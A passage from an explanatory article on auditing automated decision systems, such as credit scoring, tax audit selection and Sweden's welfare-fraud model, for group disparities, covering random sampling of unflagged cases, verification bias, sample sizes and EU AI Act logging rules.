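### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The requirements for these systems will apply from December 2, 2027, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from the leasing trade body Leaseurope. Lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards and guidelines were not ready, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by the law firm COBALT.

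The act makes evidence about the system relevant. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, will have to look for biases in their data that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. This could bring automatic approvals and denials under scrutiny even if underwriters treat every referred applicant alike.

Testing for such biases may require data that lenders avoid holding, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the act, lets providers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would work. It extends this permission to deployers, such as a bank that uses another company's scoring system, but does not require them to run the tests. Whoever uses the data must delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its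 retention period ends, and must not give anyone else access. An outside auditor may therefore have to ask the lender to compare the groups itself and share only the totals.

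## The extra data an audit needs

Auditors cannot reconstruct most of the data missing from a review log, but an organization that plans ahead can collect it. The simplest step is to record every case the system scores.

### Every scored case

The record should include the score, the threshold at the time, the route the case took (automatic approval, human review or automatic denial), the reviewer, and whether the reviewer saw the score. An auditor could then compare flag rates and count the automatic denials, which caused the whole disparity in the lending example.

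The threshold matters because organizations change it. Suppose a system flags 10% of each group's cases in January and 20% in February, after the organization lowers the threshold. If 800 of the majority's 1,000 cases arrive in January but only 200 of the minority's 1,000 do, and the rest arrive in February, the system flags 12% of the majority's cases and 18% of the minority's over the two months. An auditor who knows the thresholds can compare the groups month by month and find no gap.

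### Reviewing cases the system let through

Even a full log doesn't show which unflagged people were violators. To find out, the organization can have reviewers check a random sample of unflagged cases. In this invented example, reviewers examine every flagged case and 10% of the unflagged ones, and they always reach the right answer.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
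| Flagged | 2,400 | 1,800 |
| Violators among the flagged | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 7,600 | 8,200 |
| Unflagged cases reviewed | 760 | 820 |
| Violators found among them | 40 | 100 |
| Estimated violators missed | 400 | 1,000 |
| Share of all violators flagged | 80% | 50% |

Each sampled case represents ten cases, so the auditor estimates the total number of violators by multiplying the number found by 10, which is 1 divided by the sampling rate. The system catches 80% of the majority's violators but only 50% of the minority's. The estimated number of violators is 2,000 in each group, so the auditor can also check the parity test's main assumption.

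From the flagged cases alone, the auditor would know only that the flags were right less often for the minority (56% of the time, compared with 67%). The same figures would appear if the system caught violators equally well in both groups but flagged too many innocent minority people.

The sampling rate can vary with the score. An organization might review 20% of the cases just below the threshold, where violations are probably more common, and 1% of the rest. A violator found near the threshold then counts as 5, and one found further down counts as 100. This saves work, but finding a few more or fewer violators by chance among the low scores can change the estimate a lot.

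### Verification bias

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem when measuring how accurate a screening test is. They compare its results with a more definitive examination, such as a biopsy, but doctors order biopsies for most patients who test positive and few who test negative. Researchers who count only the patients with biopsies will overestimate the share of sick people the test detects, an error called *verification bias*.

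The majority's figures in the table show how large the error can be. Among reviewed cases, the system flagged 1,600 of 1,640 violators (98%) and 800 of 1,520 innocent people (53%). The true rates are 80% and 10%.

In 1983, the biostatistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes proposed a correction that takes the rate of disease among verified patients with a given test result and applies it to everyone with that result. The weighting in the table uses this method. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result and recorded characteristics, the sick are no more likely than the healthy to be sent for verification.

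Random sampling makes this assumption true. The assumption fails if employees pick the unflagged cases that look suspicious. Suppose they choose 760 majority cases this way and find 120 violators. Multiplying by 10 gives 1,200 missed violators instead of 400, and the system appears to catch 57% of violators instead of 80%.

### How many cases to review

When violations are rare, the sample has to be large. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of unflagged cases in the two groups that are really violations (the *miss rates*). The number of cases to review in each group is about

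(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. Distinguishing a miss rate of 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 cases per group, 5% from 10% takes about 430, and 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when violations are rare. A sample of 2,300 unflagged cases with a 1% violation rate contains 23 violators. If reviewers wrongly accuse 1% of the innocent people, they will add about 23 more and double the estimated miss rate. If they wrongly accuse 2% of innocent people in the minority, the minority's estimated miss rate will be 3%, and the auditor will find a disparity caused entirely by the reviewers' mistakes.

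### A second reviewer who cannot see the score or the group

An organization can check its reviewers by having someone else judge a sample of the same cases without knowing the score, the person's group or the first decision. The sample should mix flagged and unflagged cases, since a reviewer who knows a case was flagged can infer something about its score.

Suppose the first reviewers acted in 140 of 200 flagged cases from each group, so Δ is zero. The second reviewers acted in 140 of the majority's cases but only 110 of the minority's. Both sets of reviewers judged the same cases, so a difference in who was flagged cannot explain why they disagree more about the minority. Either the first reviewers were already harsher on minority people, or the scores made them harsher. Showing the score to a random half of the second reviewers would help separate these explanations.

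Blinding is often imperfect. A name, an address or the dialect of a post can reveal someone's group, and a moderator cannot judge a post without reading it. The second reviewers may also share the first reviewers' mistaken ideas about what fraud looks like. Their verdicts can therefore help check whether the score and the group label influenced the first reviewers, but they show only roughly who broke the rules.

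### Assigning reviewers at random

If an organization assigns cases at random and two reviewers produce different gaps between groups, the reviewers caused the difference, unless it is small enough to be chance. The auditor still has to find out which reviewer has the problem.

A reviewer who acts against one group more often may still be treating both groups equally. Suppose reviewer A acts against 70% of flagged people in both groups, while reviewer B acts against 70% of the flagged majority and 80% of the flagged minority. If 60% of the flagged majority and 80% of the flagged minority are violators, B could be acting against 90% of violators and 40% of innocent people in each group. A could be acting against 70% of violators and 70% of innocent people, in which case B is much better at distinguishing them. To find out whether this is so, the auditor needs blind second opinions or later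 outcomes. Random assignment cannot reveal a bias that all the reviewers share.

### Random audits of American taxpayers

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already runs a random review of this kind. Besides its ordinary audits, it examines a random sample of tax returns almost line by line to estimate how accurate returns are. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) combined about 148 million returns for 2014, 780,627 ordinary audits of those returns, and 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. In these data, a return counts as flagged if it was selected for an ordinary audit.

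The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighborhoods. Weighting people by their probability of being Black tends to understate a gap, just as weighting reduced a 20-point gap to 7.2 points in the earlier example. The researchers therefore added a second estimate, based on how steeply the audit rate rises with that probability. In the same example, reviewers acted against 56% of people with an 80% chance of belonging to the minority and 44% of people with a 20% chance. Dividing the 12-point difference in actions by the 60-point difference in probability gives the correct gap of 20 points. The second method overstates the gap if names and neighborhoods also predict audits for other reasons, such as poverty.

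The researchers checked both errors using the self-reported race of about 2.5 million taxpayers in North Carolina voter records, and concluded that the true gap lies between the two estimates. The IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers. Much of the disparity was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and middle incomes.

To see whether differences in underreported tax explained this, the researchers calculated audit rates for claimants who had underreported similar amounts:

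audit rate in a band = share of the group's audited returns in the band × group's audit rate / share of all the group's returns in the band

If the IRS audits 3% of a group, and the top band of underreported tax contains 20% of the group's audited returns but 10% of all its returns, the audit rate in that band is 3% × 20% / 10% = 6%. The 10% figure has to come from the random audits, because nobody knows how much tax unaudited people underreported. Black claimants had higher audit rates in every band.

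The researchers then used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of claimants:

| Returns chosen for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most underreported tax, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Most overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
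| Most overclaimed credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The disparity depends heavily on what the IRS looks for. Its main program for these claimants targets overclaimed credits, which often result from claiming a child who does not qualify. Black claimants made this mistake more often. The largest sums of unpaid tax came mostly from people who hid business income, and few of them were Black. If the IRS chose audits knowing exactly who had overclaimed credits, the gap would be smaller than the actual one, so other causes must contribute, and the researchers suggest prediction errors as one. For example, birth certificates that the IRS uses to check claims are more likely to lack information about the father when the taxpayer is Black.

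An auditor with data from only the ordinary audits could have compared the underreported tax found in each group, but could not have calculated audit rates or known that the IRS was passing over larger sums elsewhere. Ordinary audit results can also mislead. If a taxpayer doesn't answer a letter from the IRS, the agency generally disallows the claim, even though the taxpayer may be entitled to it. Black taxpayers are less likely to respond.

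### Random checks on Swedish parents

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to select parents for investigation when they claimed an allowance for staying home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyzes 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of the parents, and the other 1,047 were a random sample. The journalists got the data from a supervisory body after the agency refused to release them.

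They used the random sample to estimate how many of the 977,730 applicants belonged to each group and how often each group made mistakes. The table gives the ratio of the first group's rate to the second's:

| Groups compared | Selected by the model | Selected despite making no mistake | Share of selections that found a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
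| No degree and a degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Incomes below and above the median | 2.97 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

An auditor with only the flagged cases would have had just the last column. Parents with a foreign background who had made no mistake were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as other parents who had made no mistake. The flagged cases would, if anything, have suggested a higher bar for selecting people with a foreign background, because the model's selections were right more often for them. Its precision could be higher for this group because it also flagged a larger share of the people in it who had made mistakes. For women, the flagged cases would have shown a small difference in precision. The random sample showed that women made no more mistakes than men but were much more likely to be wrongly selected.

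The agency's own fairness procedure would have missed this. A group fails the first check if its share of the selected cases is more than double or less than half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that fail get a second check, which uses flagged cases alone. When the journalists applied both checks to the 2017 data, only people with higher education failed the first, because the model selected so few of them, and every group passed the second.

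The estimates have limits. In a sample of 1,047, the share of men (44%) has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The journalists also assumed that the model had scored every applicant, and they could not tell honest mistakes from fraud in the data. The agency did not dispute the analysis but argued that selection is no disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency suspended the model after the data protection authority intervened.

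### Spot checks while the system runs

The IRS and Swedish studies examined past cases. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which decisions to check as they are made. An AI system proposes each decision along with a confidence score. An expert checks every decision that scores below a threshold, and checks each of the others with a small probability, γ. The organization learns about the AI's high-confidence mistakes from these spot checks.

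The organization chooses α, the share of the system's errors that it is willing to let through unchecked. Each time the expert finds an error, the threshold changes by

η × (1 − π − α) / π

where π is the probability that the expert would check that decision (1 below the threshold, γ above it) and η sets the size of the steps. Suppose α is 10%, γ is 5% and η is 0.01. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 0.17, so the expert checks many more decisions. An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001. Dividing by π makes each error found in a spot check stand for the roughly 19 others that nobody checked.

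The researchers prove that the expected share of errors that escape checking differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / expected number of errors

In the example, that is 1 percentage point after 12,000 errors. The guarantee holds however the cases change over time, even if the confidence scores are worthless. Bad scores do mean more checking, though.

A more elaborate version replaces spot checks with an *exploration step*, which requires a check with a small probability, whatever the confidence score. This probability can be smaller for longer planned runs, and would be on the order of 1% for a million decisions. This version keeps the share of escaped errors below α plus a margin that shrinks over longer runs, as long as errors don't become too rare. It also saves as much of the expert's time as any method of this type can guarantee in the worst case. In tests on AI safety judgments, text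 annotation and image labeling, the methods mostly came close to their targets, though a few error rates were slightly above them.

The guarantee covers all errors together, so it can hide a disparity between groups. If 40 of the system's 800 errors about the majority escape, and 60 of its 200 errors about the minority do, the overall rate is 10%, but the group rates are 5% and 30%. Running the method separately for each group would help only with enough data. With 200 errors and the settings above, the margin is 60 percentage points.

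If the organization logs π for every decision, an auditor can also use the spot checks to estimate missed errors by group, as with the random sample of unflagged cases. Each error found with a 5% chance of a check counts as 20. But the method assumes that the expert is always right. If the expert saw the AI's proposal and tended to accept it, the system would look more accurate than it is.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

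The EU's AI Act will require organizations to keep some logs, but does not clearly require a full log. Article 12, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require providers of these systems and organizations that use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

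This wording does not limit logs to flagged cases, but the articles do not mention unflagged cases, scores or thresholds. A regulator could reasonably argue that monitoring a system requires knowing which cases it did not flag. The act's one detailed list of what to record concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. The list includes the people who verified each result, which would help an audit of reviewers, but it requires the input data only for searches that led to a match.

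Six months is also short for an audit. The Swedish journalists made their first request in 2021 and used cases from 2017. Many borrowers who default do so more than six months after the lender's decision.

None of these duties applies yet. They start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, policing and decisions about public benefits. Content moderation is not on that list. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, they start on August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. European standards bodies are still working on most of the technical standards, which may settle how detailed the logs must be. The 2024 text exempts many systems already in use until their design changes significantly.

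### Objections on grounds of privacy and cost

A full log contains information about people nobody suspected, and someone could leak it or use it for another purpose. Organizations can reduce these risks by keeping few details about unflagged cases and storing group membership separately. In the tax study, Treasury economists matched names to voter records in a secure environment and gave the other researchers only anonymized results.

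Stronger privacy protection can make an audit less informative. The Swedish data came in five versions that could not be linked, each with a single characteristic, such as sex or foreign background. The journalists therefore could not check whether women with a foreign background fared worse than other women.

Uncertainty about the law can also stop organizations from looking for disparities. Riksrevisionen (2026), Sweden's national audit office, examined work against ethnic discrimination at seven agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency, and reported signs of discrimination in decisions at several state agencies. The Swedish Government replied that agencies were unsure which methods they could use to look for such risks, and that it had asked the equality ombudsman to support them. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, organizations that use high-risk AI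 may process sensitive data for bias checks under the EU's new permission only when this is strictly necessary to prevent harms such as unlawful discrimination.

Random review also burdens innocent people. The IRS typically freezes low-income taxpayers' refunds during an audit, and an audit can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to. An organization could avoid much of this burden by paying the claim on time and reviewing only the documents it already has, but it would miss violations that only an interview or home visit would reveal.

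The Swedish agency refused to disclose even how many people its models had flagged. It also justified this secrecy by arguing that fraudsters could use the information. That is a fair reason to keep a model's inputs from the public, but a weak reason to withhold totals by group. It is not a reason to avoid random checks, because fraudsters cannot escape them by changing what they write on a form.

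Time and money are a more serious problem. Distinguishing a 1% miss rate from a 2% one would require reviewing about 4,600 unflagged cases in total, which would uncover about 70 violations. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 2,300 hours. Elzayn and colleagues put the average cost of auditing a return with the Earned Income Tax Credit at $23.09, or $369.70 if the return includes substantial business income. At those prices, 4,600 audits would cost about $106,000 or $1.7 million, respectively, and thorough random audits would cost more.

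An agency can also use the same sample to estimate how much money it loses to errors and to train its next model on cases the current one did not select. Random audits made up only about 2% of the IRS's audits of 2014 returns.

Auditors can also stop early if the evidence is clear. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested a method that examines one case at a time until it has enough evidence that a gap is above or below a permitted limit. The method often reached no verdict when the true gap was near the limit. Comparing how a model treats people with the same true status was harder than comparing everyone, because fewer cases qualified. An audit of missed violations has the same difficulty, since most of the cases auditors review turn out to be innocent.

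In lending, reviewing a denied application cannot show whether the applicant would have repaid. To learn how often such applicants repay, the lender has to approve a random sample of the people it would normally turn away and accept the losses from those who default. It could limit these losses by making smaller loans or choosing only applicants just below its cutoff. But small loans may be easier to repay, and results for applicants near the cutoff reveal little about those far below it.
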